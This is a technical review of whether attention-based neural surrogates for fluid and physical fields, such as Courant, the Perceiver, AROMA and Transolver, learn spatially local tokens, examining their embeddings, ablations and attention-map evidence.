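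Li, Si and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Learnable Fourier Features for Multi-Dimensional Spatial Positional Encoding*. In their tests of position embeddings, attention models with learnable frequencies generated images better than those with fixed ones. Their setting is closer to Courant's than fitting a single image is. Comparing Courant's frequencies before and after training would show directly whether its kernel is still close to Gaussian.

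Courant uses one embedding for both the encoder and the decoder, which could help make attention local. If the decoder had its own independent frequencies, the dot product of the two embeddings would average (d/2) exp(−2π²σ²(|x|² + |p|²)), which is largest at x = 0 for every token, wherever its anchor is. Learned matrices could compensate by translating one set of waves into the other, but training would have to find that translation. With a shared embedding, a matrix product close to the identity is enough.

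### The Perceiver's plaid patterns

The Perceiver, on which Courant is based, also combines Fourier features, cross-attention and a small set of latent vectors, but its published attention maps look nothing like local patches. Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver*, trained it to name the object in ImageNet photographs. It works as follows:

1. Each of the 50,176 pixels becomes a vector that contains its colour and Fourier features of its position.
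2. A set of 512 latent vectors gathers information from the pixels by cross-attention. The latents supply the queries, so each latent's weights sum to one over the pixels.
3. The latents exchange information through six self-attention blocks.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has read the image eight times, then averages the latents and converts the result into a label.

This network named the correct object 78.0% of the time, about as often as a standard convolutional network. In the first cross-attention layer, many attention maps showed traces of the photograph, such as the outline of a dog. In later layers, the maps were plaid lattices that covered the whole image at a range of spatial frequencies.

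Much of this plaid follows from the embedding. Jaegle and colleagues encoded the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately, each with 64 evenly spaced frequencies. A linear layer turns these features into keys. Apart from the effects of colour and normalisation, a latent's score at a pixel must therefore be a function of horizontal position plus a function of vertical position. If both functions oscillate, one makes vertical stripes and the other horizontal, and their sum is a plaid. Training determines the frequencies and strengths of the stripes.

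Encoding the axes separately also changes the shape of the similarity. Li and colleagues plotted the similarity for a sinusoidal encoding of this kind, and it fell off much more slowly along the two axes than in other directions. For Fourier features that combine both coordinates, as Courant's do, the plot showed a round bump.

However, the maps show the scores before the softmax. Jaegle and colleagues plotted these because the weights after the softmax were "very sparse and hard to interpret". The softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding to a score multiplies the weight. If each set of stripes adds 4 to the score, a pixel where two stripes cross gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a pixel on only one stripe. A plaid of scores can therefore become a grid of separate dots, or a single spot if one crossing has a much higher score than the others. Even local attention can have scores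 that are the sum of a horizontal and a vertical function, as when they fall with the square of the distance. The maps are good evidence that the scores had global structure, but weaker evidence about where the final weights lay.

The plaid was absent when the researchers replaced the Fourier features with position encodings learned from scratch, so they concluded that the Fourier features were at least partly responsible. But the comparison also changed the number of cross-attention layers. The network with learned encodings was unstable with eight, so they used only one, whereas the clearest plaids in the Fourier network were in its later layers. The network with learned encodings reached 70.9% accuracy and a Fourier network with one cross-attention layer reached 76.7%, so the number of layers explains little of the gap in accuracy. The attention maps of that one-layer Fourier network would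 be a fairer comparison for the plaid.

More recent work on text supports the idea that an encoding's frequencies influence attention. *FourierQK* (2026) adds a learnable frequency selector to the queries and keys of a language model. With sinusoidal position encodings, the selector drifted to a period of about 80 tokens, although the useful pattern in the text had a period of about 60. *FourierQK* attributes this drift to the low frequencies in the encoding.

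Courant differs from the Perceiver in ways that could favour local attention. Its frequencies are random, point in all directions and, at σ = 0.3, are very low. The Perceiver's waves complete between 1 and 112 cycles across the image, while a typical Courant wave completes about 0.6 of a cycle along either axis over the same width in coordinate units. This makes it hard for Courant's initial features to form fine lattices, although training or the decoder's nonlinear network could add higher frequencies. Smooth, broad patches in Courant's attention may partly reflect the low σ.

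Courant's tokens also start at anchors, whereas the Perceiver's latents start as learned vectors with no assigned position, so there is no p for a bump to centre on. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) applies attention to groups of Fourier features. The weights depend on the input position, but each weighted item is a set of waves, so there is no reason for it to have a particular location.

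The tasks also differ. The Perceiver produces one label per image from the average of all its latents, so it can discard a feature's location once it has recognised the object. Courant predicts a value at every point, so a token that carries information about one region is directly useful. The Perceiver shows that Fourier features and cross-attention do not reliably give local scores, but it differs from Courant in frequencies, anchors and task, so comparing the two can't show which of these matters most.

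## What did the Courant experiments find?

Kumar and colleagues designed Courant's architecture to favour local tokens, but they claim that nothing in the loss specified the regions that appeared. The evidence is mostly pictures from three flow problems, so its strength depends on what else could have produced the same pictures.

### How Courant makes a prediction

1. Farthest-point sampling chooses the anchors. It starts from one input point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen.
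2. The random Fourier features of each anchor's position become the starting vector of one token.
3. An encoder with three levels fills the tokens with information. At each level, every token gathers information from the input points by cross-attention, and the tokens then exchange information by self-attention.
4. For flows that change over time, a neural differential equation advances the tokens. A network computes each token's rate of change, and the model adds that rate, multiplied by the time step, to the token.
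5. To predict the field at a point, the decoder builds a query from the point's Fourier features and its distance from the wall. One cross-attention layer and an affine read-out turn the tokens into the predicted values.

The sampling in step 1 spreads the anchors fairly evenly through space, even when the mesh is much finer near a wall. It also runs separately on each mesh, so the twelfth token in one simulation may be far from the twelfth token in another. An engineer would have to identify a token by its position rather than its number.

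The cylinder and the mesh do not move during a simulation, so the queries in step 5 stay the same over time. If an attention weight changes, the cause must be a change in the tokens.

### The data and the loss

| | Cylinder | Branched pipe | Centrifugal pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 2D, changes over time | 3D, steady | 3D, steady |
| Simulations | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Mesh cells (approximate) | 2,000 | 37,000 | 300,000 |
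| Tokens | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Encoder input | Whole mesh | Boundary points | Boundary points |
| What varies | Radius and position of the cylinder | Plate angle and opening, duct angles, inlet speed | Inlet and impeller size, blade pitch, inlet speed |

Kumar and colleagues trained on 70% of the simulations (140 for the cylinder and 210 for each steady problem) and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They used a single random seed, 42, so nobody can tell whether a second training run would give the tokens similar regions, or whether a small difference in error between two versions of the model is noise.

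The loss for these three problems contained only an L2 prediction loss, which depends on the squared error of the output. One of the additional benchmarks, on fluid seeping through porous material, also included a term based on the field's derivatives. This doesn't affect the claim about locality, because the published pictures of contributions all come from the three main problems.

Weight decay is less clear. It is an option in the optimiser, AdamW, that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. Kumar and colleagues list coefficients of 0.00001 or 0.0001 for the additional benchmarks but none for the main three. PyTorch's default, given in *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, is 0.01, at least a hundred times larger. If they kept the default, decay alone would have roughly halved an otherwise unchanging parameter over the pipe model's 315,000 training steps, and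 shrunk one by about 14% over the pump model's 63,000. Weight decay may have acted as a structure penalty even though the loss did not include one.

### Accuracy

The experiments mainly compare Courant with Transolver and the Universal Physics Transformer (UPT), another surrogate that compresses its input into tokens. They use the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error relative to the size of the field. Courant's error was higher than Transolver's on the cylinder (0.17 against 0.13) and lower on the pump (0.17 against 0.29). Courant generally did better than UPT.

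Courant is also the smallest of the three. Its cylinder model has 1.3 million parameters and trained in 7.1 hours, compared with 3.9 million and 11.8 hours for Transolver and 5.2 million and 24.4 hours for UPT. But the cylinder models made different numbers of passes through the training set, with 500 for Courant, 300 for UPT and 100 for Transolver.

Courant did worse on small problems with regular grids, where models designed for such grids had the lowest errors. It tied with UPT for the best result on a three-dimensional fluid benchmark.

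Courant's most compact contributions appeared on the cylinder, where its error was about 30% higher than Transolver's. This doesn't show that locality reduces accuracy, because the two models differ in size and in many other ways. Kumar and colleagues also trained several versions of Courant, each with one component changed or removed, and comparing these is more informative.

| Version | Cylinder error | Pipe error | Pump error |
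|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.17 | 0.097 | 0.18 |
| No distance from the wall | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Separate position embeddings for encoder and decoder | 0.19 | 0.096 | 0.18 |
| Learned anchors | 0.19 | 0.089 | 0.16 |
| Learned queries with no positions | 0.19 | 0.094 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian window in encoder and decoder | – | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian window in decoder only | – | 0.10 | 0.17 |
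| Gaussian window in encoder only | – | 0.10 | 0.18 |

These figures measure only accuracy. Kumar and colleagues did not report how local the contributions were in each version, so the table cannot show which component produced the locality.

They also varied the size of each component. Adding tokens had the largest and most consistent effect, lowering error on all three problems. This is consistent with each token covering its own region, since more tokens would mean finer regions. But adding tokens also increases the model's overall capacity, so this result does not distinguish a local solution from a global one.

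### The largest contributions

For each problem, Kumar and colleagues plotted the eight tokens with the largest contributions in two test cases. In the cylinder problem, these contributions were mostly compact and separate, and occupied recognisable parts of the flow around the cylinder and in its wake. The contributions in the pipe and pump problems were similar but less compact.

The eight tokens are an eighth of the cylinder model's tokens and about 3% of the pipe or pump model's. The pictures don't show what the other tokens do, or what share of the field the eight account for. The choice of tokens may also favour compact ones. Kumar and colleagues say they selected tokens by highest norm or highest peak, and if two contributions have the same total size, the more concentrated one has the higher peak.

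Pictures can also hide how widely attention is spread. Suppose that at every point the leading token has half the attention weight and the other 63 share the rest equally, with about 0.008 each. On a colour scale from 0 to 0.5, each token would appear as a clean patch on an empty background, even though half the weight at every point would come from tokens that seem absent there. The effective number of tokens would be about 16. If the leading token had 99% of the weight, the picture would look nearly the same, but the effective number would be close to 1.

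Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They call their analysis "primarily qualitative and visual" and write that their claims about space and time rely on inspection instead of formal metrics. They could easily compute the two measures of concentration described earlier from the attention weights and contributions they already have.

On the cylinder, the map that colours each point by its highest-weighted token has compact, contiguous regions. Any softmax decoder divides the points by leading token, and contiguous regions are unsurprising because the scores vary smoothly with position, so neighbouring mesh points usually share a leading token. If the Fourier features have low frequencies, even random weights could give fairly large regions. Comparing the map with one from an untrained Courant would show how much training added. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical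 equations, uses untrained networks as a reference for this reason.

Kumar and colleagues compare the result to adaptive hp-refinement, a finite element technique that uses smaller elements (h) or higher-degree polynomials (p) where the solution needs more detail. The analogy is loose because refinement adds unknowns, whereas Courant has a fixed number of tokens for a given problem. At most, Courant can redistribute its tokens, which is closer to moving a mesh's nodes without adding new ones. Showing even that would require measuring whether the tokens' regions are smaller where the flow changes more sharply.

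### Weights in the wake and at the wall

More informative pictures show the attention weights of three cylinder tokens over time. One token follows the vortex shedding just behind the cylinder, and another follows the same pattern further downstream. The third stays in the boundary layer, the thin layer of fluid that the cylinder's surface slows down.

The weights in the wake change even though the anchors and queries are fixed, so the tokens must carry information about the current state of the flow. Accurate prediction does not require the weights to change. Courant could in principle keep them fixed and change only its tokens' values, just as proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) uses fixed modes with changing coefficients.

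But some change in the weights is almost unavoidable. If a token's value rises and falls as the cylinder sheds vortices, its key will usually change too. This alters the token's own weight and, through the shared denominator, the other tokens' weights. Weights that oscillate with the shedding are therefore weak evidence of specialisation. A patch of weight that moved downstream at the speed of a vortex would be stronger evidence, and researchers could test for it by tracking the centre of the patch.

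The token at the wall has a simpler possible explanation. The decoder receives each point's distance from the wall as part of the query, so one token can respond to that number alone. Suppose a token's score is 6 − 20d, where d is the distance in cylinder diameters, and the other 63 tokens have scores of zero:

| Distance from wall (diameters) | Token's attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
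| 0.3 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 |

A plot of this weight over the domain would show a thin ring around the cylinder throughout the simulation. The ring would look like a boundary-layer component even though its shape depends only on the geometry. The network would still have had to learn to use the distance this way, but it would not have had to identify the boundary layer from the flow.

The network relies on the distance. Without it, the error rises by 96% on the pipe (from 0.097 to 0.19), 22% on the pump and 24% on the cylinder. The paper's text gives the increase as 30–40% on every problem, which does not match its table. A strong effect makes sense physically, because the fluid's velocity must fall to zero at a stationary wall, and a network given the distance can reproduce this more easily. Transolver and UPT also received the distance, so it did not give Courant an unfair advantage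 in the comparison.

Kumar and colleagues trained the cylinder model without the distance input but published only its error. If that model's attention maps still show a token that stays at the wall, the network can find the boundary layer without being given the distance. If they don't, the distance input was probably responsible for the token.

### The shedding frequency

The cylinder in the paper's frequency analysis sheds vortices at about 0.022 cycles per second, or once every 45 seconds. Kumar and colleagues measured this with three virtual probes in the wake. They then used the neural differential equation to advance the tokens for 40 steps of ten seconds. They reduced each token's 128 numbers to a few principal components (the combinations that vary most) and computed how strongly each component oscillated at each frequency. The strongest oscillation was at the shedding frequency.

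The match is coarse, because a 400-second record cannot separate frequencies less than about 0.0025 cycles per second apart, which is 11% of the shedding frequency. The published chart shows only the seven tokens with the most power at the shedding frequency and the three with the least.

More importantly, the peak is evidence of how the internal state changes over time, not of whether its parts are local in space. Any internal state that can reproduce a periodic wake has to repeat at the wake's frequency. The coefficients of POD modes do this even though the modes are global. Nair, Brunton and Taira (2017), in *Networked oscillator based modeling and control of unsteady wakes*, treat each pair of modes from a periodic cylinder wake as a single oscillator. *Phase-Controlled Time-Dependent Modal Analysis of Vortex-Gust Interaction with a Cylinder Wake* (2026) also finds that one pair of modes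 represents the shedding and that their coefficients trace a closed loop.

Neural networks without spatial tokens also produce the kind of error peak that Kumar and colleagues found. Samanta and Behera (2026), in *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reduced each snapshot of a wake to as few as four numbers, each drawing on the whole field. A second network predicted how the four numbers would change. Its errors oscillated at the shedding frequency, and 97–98% of the error came from the timing of the oscillation. A square cylinder shed vortices at a clearly different frequency from a round one, and the error peak moved to that frequency.

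The difference between Courant's tokens is more relevant to locality than the peak itself. Kumar and colleagues report that some tokens carry the shedding signal and others do not. We would expect this if some tokens represented the wake and others represented steadier fluid elsewhere, but it would also happen if the network barely used some tokens. Plotting all 64 tokens by their power at the shedding frequency and the position of their contributions would help to separate these explanations.

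Kumar and colleagues also suggest monitoring a surrogate in service by its frequency. Courant was trained on predictions about 100 seconds ahead, and its frequency stayed within 20% of the correct value for roughly 300 seconds before drifting lower. Monitoring the frequency could help warn of complete failure, since the oscillation eventually dies out. But a 20% frequency error puts the prediction half a cycle out after two and a half cycles, with a vortex on the wrong side of the wake. Samanta and Behera found that a timing error of a few thousandths of a cycle over a whole prediction caused nearly all of their model's long-term error. The frequency peak can therefore be in the right place while the error in the predicted field grows.

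### Steady flows and the Gaussian window

Kumar and colleagues report that the contributions were less compact on the pipe and pump than on the cylinder. Several differences between the problems could explain this. The pipe and pump flows are steady and three-dimensional, and use four times as many tokens. Their encoder also receives only boundary points, whereas the cylinder's encoder receives the current flow over the whole mesh. A cylinder token can therefore use the velocity near its anchor to predict the velocity nearby a moment later, while the pipe and pump models have to infer the interior flow from the boundary.

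To make the steady contributions more compact, Kumar and colleagues added a Gaussian window to the attention. For a token with its anchor at p, the window adds −|p − x|²/σ² to the score at x, where σ sets the width. With this term, a token's score falls with the square of the distance, as in the earlier example with three anchors. The starting width is proportional to the size of the domain divided by the square root of the number of tokens. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a model with 256 tokens starts with a width of one sixteenth of the domain. The window then multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by the following factors:

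| Distance from anchor (fraction of domain size) | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.37 |
| 1/8 | 0.018 |
| 1/4 | 0.0000001 |

This strongly favors locality from the first training step. In a cube, 256 evenly spaced anchors would be about 1/6 of its width apart, so each window would fall almost to zero at the next anchor. Training can widen or narrow the windows, and a small network can move the anchors, so the final windows may be wider than the initial ones.

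With the window, the contributions became visibly tighter. The error rose from 0.097 to 0.11 on the pipe and fell from 0.18 to 0.17 on the pump. These changes are small and come from a single seed, and the version with the window has about 6% more parameters.

This comparison shows that a more local solution existed with nearly the same accuracy, but training on the prediction loss alone did not reach it. On the steady flows, the standard architecture did not determine a substantial part of the locality, which came from an explicit distance term. Kumar and colleagues did not test the window on the cylinder, so it is unknown how much more compact those contributions could become.

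They also trained versions with the window in only the encoder or only the decoder. A decoder window directly restricts where a token contributes, while an encoder window restricts only which input points a token draws on. Pictures from the encoder-only version would therefore show whether tokens that gather information locally also come to contribute locally, but the paper reports only that version's errors.

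### Do the tokens need anchors?

Each anchor's position is the most obvious architectural source of locality. Kumar and colleagues tested two alternatives to farthest-point sampling. In one, training adjusts the anchors' positions. In the other, which they call abstract learned queries, the tokens start as learned vectors without positions, as in the Perceiver.

On the steady flows, the tokens without positions did slightly better than the standard ones, with errors of 0.094 against 0.097 on the pipe and 0.16 against 0.18 on the pump, so accurate predictions there don't depend on anchored tokens. On the cylinder, removing positions raised the error from 0.17 to 0.19, but so did using learned anchors. The standard tokens may therefore have done better on the cylinder because their anchors are fitted to each mesh, since the cylinder's size and location vary widely between simulations.

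Separating the encoder's and decoder's position embeddings makes it harder to match a point with a nearby anchor. This change also raised the cylinder error from 0.17 to 0.19 but made almost no difference on the pipe or pump.

All three changes weaken the link between a token and a place on the mesh, and all three reduce accuracy only on the cylinder, where the contributions were also most compact. This would make sense if the cylinder model relied on matching positions much more than the steady models did. The differences are small, and with one seed they could be partly chance. Measuring the effective number of tokens in each version would test this idea more directly. If the tokens without positions still formed compact regions on the cylinder, anchors could not be the main cause of the locality there.

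## Do other models of physical fields become local without being told to?

Kumar and colleagues trained a version of Courant whose tokens had no anchors, but they published only its errors. Serrano, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used tokens without anchors in their surrogate, AROMA, and they tested which part of the field each token affects.

### AROMA: tokens without anchors

AROMA works as follows:

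1. The encoder starts from a set of 32 to 256 learned vectors, none of which has an assigned position.
2. On irregular meshes, these vectors first gather information about the mesh, by cross-attention to the Fourier features of its points.
3. They gather the values of the field by a second cross-attention.
4. A linear layer shrinks each vector to 8 or 16 numbers, which form one latent token.
5. A separate network predicts the tokens at the next time step.
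6. The decoder expands the tokens and lets them exchange information by self-attention. Cross-attention then produces a vector for each point x, and a small nonlinear network turns that vector into the field value.

Because of the nonlinear network in step 6, the prediction does not split exactly into one contribution per token.

In the encoder, as in the Perceiver, each token's weights sum to one over the input points, so they show where the token's information comes from. Nothing forces the tokens to collectively cover the whole region. The weights depend on the positions of the mesh points but not on the flow, so each token draws on the same places throughout a simulation.

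For flow around a cylinder, Serrano and colleagues plotted the attention weights of a few tokens. In the first cross-attention, the tokens drew on large parts of the region. In the second, the weights were sharper and followed the geometry. Comparing two layers of a trained network does not show how locality develops during training. Serrano and colleagues also don't report how wide the areas the tokens attended to are.

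### Replacing one token

Their second test used Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of shock waves. They encoded a snapshot into 32 tokens, replaced one token with its values from later in the same simulation, and decoded the result to see where the output changed. For each of the eight tokens they show, the change was local. Near the ends of the region, the changes also reflected the data's periodic boundary conditions, which join the two ends.

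This is better evidence than an attention map because it measures a token's effect, and a token can draw on a small region and still influence the whole output. On Burgers' equation, the effect stayed local even though AROMA's decoder has two self-attention layers, which could have spread a change in one token to all the others before the final cross-attention. The replacement values are ones the token actually takes, although a mixture of one later token and 31 earlier ones may never have occurred in training.

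Together, the tokens in this test hold 32 × 8 = 256 numbers, while each snapshot has only 100 points, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the locality.

The main weakness is that the evidence consists of pictures. Serrano and colleagues could have reported what share of the total change fell within a given distance of its centre, and how that share varied across all 32 tokens.

### Did a penalty make AROMA local?

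AROMA's encoder and decoder did not train on reconstruction error alone. The encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in a token, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. The loss includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which for each number is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 carries no information and adds nothing to the term, while one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds 2.3. Serrano and colleagues multiplied the term by 0.0001 or 0.00001, so the pressure was weak, but it still favors leaving spare numbers unused. In one fluid simulation, they judged six of 16 tokens to be the most influential and noted that tokens with a high variance do not affect the prediction.

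The KL term contains no positions or distances, so it does not reward locality directly. It could still affect how information divides among the tokens, but it is not obvious whether this would make them more or less local. Serrano and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius, which found that networks trained with a KL term tend to align their internal numbers with principal components. For snapshots of a field, principal components are the modes of proper orthogonal decomposition, which are global.

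Serrano and colleagues also trained a version of AROMA with weight decay instead of the KL penalty. Its prediction error was lower than the original's on Burgers' equation (0.034 against 0.037) and on one two-dimensional flow (0.050 against 0.105), but higher on a more turbulent flow (0.21 against 0.12). They did not repeat the token replacement on this version, so the paper doesn't show whether AROMA's tokens would be local without the KL penalty.

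### Local tokens from a plain squared error

A similar test on images had no such penalty. A neural field is a network that takes a position and returns the value there, which for an image is a colour. In *Locality-Aware Generalizable Implicit Neural Representation* (2023), Lee, Kim and colleagues trained an encoder that turns an image into 256 tokens without assigned positions. To produce the colour at a position, a decoder uses Fourier features of that position and cross-attention to collect information from the tokens, then applies further nonlinear layers. The loss was the squared error of the output, and the training details list no weight decay.

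Lee and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen token with zeros and plotted how the output changed. The change stayed within one region of the image. When they repeated the test with an earlier decoder, Instance Pattern Composers (IPC), using the same kind of encoder and the same number of tokens, the change spread over the whole image.

The difference makes sense algebraically, because IPC stacks the tokens into a matrix and multiplies the features at every position by it. Each token therefore sets one internal channel for the entire image, and its effect can be local only if later layers cancel it elsewhere. Cross-attention made local tokens possible, and training with only a squared-error loss produced them.

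The result also held for light fields, which assign a colour to each ray of light entering a camera. Each ray has six coordinates and doesn't lie on a regular grid, but removing a token still changed only part of the rendered picture. As with AROMA, the evidence is visual. The removed token is replaced with a vector of zeros, which the decoder may never receive in normal use, so the size of the change is less meaningful than its location.

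Lee and colleagues ran two more experiments relevant to how sharp the division should be. When they had each position select exactly one token, which would strictly partition the image, training became unstable and the network ended up using only a few tokens. They also varied the highest frequency in the query's Fourier features. Accuracy was better with a maximum of 16 than with 128, which fits the idea that choosing a token requires only a rough position.

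*Tokenized Neural Fields* describes a related design, in which positions also query learned tokens by cross-attention, and reports "emergent specialization" among the tokens. A specialised token need not be local, since it could handle one colour or one range of frequencies across the whole image.

In both replacement tests, the network learned to reproduce its own input, so the information it needed at each position was available at that position. Predicting the pressure on a car from its shape is harder in this respect, because the pressure at each point depends on the whole car.

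### Transolver: readable slices that need not be local

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Transolver*, designed a surrogate for problems of this second kind. Every mesh point keeps its own vector of features throughout the network. Each layer updates these vectors in five steps:

1. A linear layer turns a point's features into one score for each of a small number of slices. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one at that point.
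2. Each slice gets a token, which is the average of all the points' features, weighted by how strongly each point belongs to the slice.
3. The tokens exchange information by self-attention.
4. Each point receives the sum of the new tokens, multiplied by its weights from step 1.
5. A small nonlinear network processes each point separately.

Suppose three points have feature values of 10, 8 and 0, and weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for slice A. Their weights for slice B are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token for A is (9 + 6.4 + 0)/1.8 = 8.6, and the token for B is (1 + 1.6 + 0)/1.2 = 2.2. If step 3 leaves the tokens unchanged, the first point receives 0.9 × 8.6 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 7.9.

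The slice weights form a partition of unity, as Courant's attention weights do. But slices have no anchors, and the scores depend on a point's features rather than on distance, so two points far apart can have similar weights if their features are similar. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage over dividing a mesh into neighbourhoods. On a car, one slice grouped the windscreen, the licence plate and a headlight, which is not a local grouping but is one an engineer can understand, because all three face the oncoming air.

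### How concentrated are the slices?

Wu and colleagues write that softmax makes the slice weights "low-entropy", meaning that each point belongs mainly to a few slices, but softmax doesn't guarantee this. Wen and Mishra measured how concentrated the weights are in a Transolver with 32 slices, trained to predict the flow around cars in the DrivAerML dataset. They also compared Transolver with a variant that replaces the self-attention in step 3 with a linear map applied to each token separately. Across nine benchmarks, the variant's error was between 2.6% lower and 7.9% higher than the standard model's, so attention among the tokens adds little to Transolver's accuracy.

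| | Standard | Without token attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy at a point, first layer (maximum 3.47) | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| Mean entropy at a point, last layer | 2.48 | 2.22 |
| Effective number of slices at a point, last layer | 12 | 9 |
| Effective number of slices in use overall, last layer | 15.4 | 20.4 |

After training, the first layer spread every point almost evenly over all 32 slices. In the last layer, the slices formed coherent patterns on recognisable parts of the car, such as the upper body, front and sides, but a typical point was still divided among about 12 slices.

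The table's last row makes the standard model look even more diffuse. If the two effective numbers are comparable, the model used about 15 slices on the whole car and about 12 at any one point, so a point's position is only weakly related to which slices it uses. Without token attention the figures are 20 and 9, a much clearer division. Wen and Mishra suggest that the slices may do more to direct information when the tokens cannot interact. In this one comparison, on one dataset, a change elsewhere in the architecture seems to have affected how sharply the network divides its points, although the loss was the same.

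The slices look cleaner in the pictures than in these numbers, because Wen and Mishra scale each slice's colours to its own maximum. A slice whose weight never exceeds 0.1 looks as vivid as one that reaches 1.

They also matched the slices of the two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The three closest pairs scored 0.82, 0.72 and 0.69. This suggests the two training runs produced some of the same regions, but with assignments this diffuse, chance could account for much of the match. Slice weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a positive similarity. If two unrelated slices each have weights whose standard deviation equals their mean, their expected similarity is about 0.5. If the standard deviation is half the mean, it is about 0.8. Picking the three best pairs of 32 raises the scores further. Shuffling one model's values over the car and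 matching the slices again would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

Even low entropy would not make the slices local, since one slice could still combine the windscreen with the licence plate.

### Why Transolver has less reason to divide space

A likely reason the slices are diffuse is that local detail does not have to pass through them. Each point keeps its own features from layer to layer, so the slices need to carry only the information each point needs about the rest of the car. In AROMA and Courant, by contrast, the decoder gets nearly everything it uses to predict the field at a point from the tokens.

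The effect of adding tokens fits this explanation. Wen and Mishra increased the number of slices from 8 to 256 on one car dataset, and the error varied by only 0.6%. When Serrano and colleagues increased AROMA's tokens from 64 to 256 on a two-dimensional flow, the reconstruction error fell from 0.027 to 0.010. The tasks differ as well as the architectures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Forcing Transolver's slices to be local can also make the model less accurate. *AI4Plasma II* (2026), a study of surrogates for plasma between two electrodes, replaced the learned slices with a fixed 4 × 4 division of the region and kept everything else the same. The fixed blocks gave higher error with both 100 and 1,000 training examples, based on five pairs of training runs at each size. They had hard edges and could not adapt to the plasma, so locality may not have caused the higher error. But the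 experiment gives no sign that the learned slices approximated a regular grid.

### Sharper slices and more geometry

Later versions of Transolver changed these assignments in different ways. According to *PoreML* (2026), a study of flow through porous materials, Transolver++ (2025) adds a learned temperature at every point, so that a point can be assigned to one slice where the physics changes abruptly and spread over several where it is smooth. *One Scale at a Time* (2026) gives this temperature as the exponential of a linear function of the point's features, which keeps it positive.

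Transolver++ also adds random noise to the scores during training. If two slices have nearly equal scores, the noise often changes which one is higher. When that makes the prediction worse, training can reduce the harm by widening the gap between the scores. The noise may therefore favour concentrated assignments, even though the loss has no term for them. Neither change uses distance, so the slices can become sharper but remain scattered.

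GeoTransolver (2025) instead adds information about the neighbourhood, using cross-attention at every layer to bring in features of the geometry within balls of several sizes. Kumar and colleagues explain that its designers thought Transolver's global slices lacked geometric grounding. Each point gets more local information, but the slices stay global, so an engineer still cannot assign a slice to a place.

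### The price of an exact split

Wen and Mishra also tested a design much closer to Courant's. It forms the slices once, runs an eight-layer transformer on the tokens, and returns the result to the points once, through an affine read-out. This model had more parameters than the standard Transolver (4.4 million versus 3.9 million), but its error was 2.2 to 6.8 times as high, the highest of the main variants on all nine benchmarks.

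The affine read-out caused much of this. Wen and Mishra added four small nonlinear blocks that process each point separately after the read-out:

| Benchmark | Error with affine read-out, relative to Transolver | Error with nonlinear blocks added |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV, car surface | 2.87 | 1.28 |
| DrivAerML, car surface | 6.31 | 3.02 |

The blocks removed 85% of the excess error on the first benchmark and 62% on the second, but with them the output no longer splits exactly into contributions. The rest of the gap on DrivAerML arises because information passes between distant points only once. In a separate set of models, which kept the nonlinear processing of each point in every layer, the error fell from 1.38 times Transolver's with one such exchange to 1.12 times with two and 1.02 times with four.

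An affine read-out limits the predicted field to a combination of the weight functions. If none of those functions changes sharply at the edge of a wing mirror, the prediction can't either. A nonlinear block at each point can create a sharp change from smooth functions.

Courant's results against Transolver are less one-sided. Its error was seven to eight times Transolver's on the standard benchmarks for flow over an aerofoil and through a two-dimensional pipe, and 3.7 times Transolver's on one for stress in an elastic material. On five other problems its error was within about 30% of Transolver's, and on the pump it was lower.

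The penalty may well be smaller in Courant, because its weight functions can adapt to the solution. Wen and Mishra's model computes the slice weights from a point's own input features, whereas Courant compares a nonlinear query with tokens that carry information about the whole flow. The two comparisons also differ in model size and training. Some of Courant's losses may come from compressing the input rather than from its exact split. The Universal Physics Transformer, which also compresses, had 26 times Transolver's error on the aerofoil. Kumar and colleagues did not train a version of Courant with nonlinear layers after the attention step, which would directly measure how much accuracy Courant loses through the exact split.

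Tokens can have local effects without an exact decomposition. The decoders in AROMA and in Lee and colleagues' network are both nonlinear, and changing one token still had a local effect. The nonlinear layers mattered a great deal for accuracy in Lee and colleagues' image experiments, which measured it as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where an extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. On a set of photographs, the network reached 37.5 decibels with cross-attention and a specially designed nonlinear decoder. With cross-attention and a simpler stack of nonlinear layers, it reached 33.9, slightly below the 34.1 of the global IPC decoder, so cross-attention alone did not improve accuracy on these photographs. An engineer who wants both accuracy and local parts may do better with a nonlinear decoder and replacement tests than with a decomposition that is exact by design.

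### Models with locality built in

Equivariant neural fields (2025) build locality into the design instead of leaving it to training. They give each token a position and compute attention from that position relative to the query point. *Neural Field Tokenizations with Hierarchy and Spatial Locality Priors* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2026) says that these models also weight the tokens with Gaussians. Built-in locality did not guarantee accuracy on the cylinder flow, where Kumar and colleagues' own implementation of the model had an error of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for Courant.

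Urbano and colleagues impose locality in both the encoder and the decoder of their model, LH-NeF. The encoder sorts the input points along a space-filling curve, a path that visits the whole region and tends to keep neighbours together. It cuts the sequence into groups, applies attention within each group, then merges neighbouring groups into larger ones. The decoder computes the value at x from only the nearest groups, weighted by Gaussians with learned shapes. Training minimises the absolute error of the output, with no sparsity penalty on the tokens.

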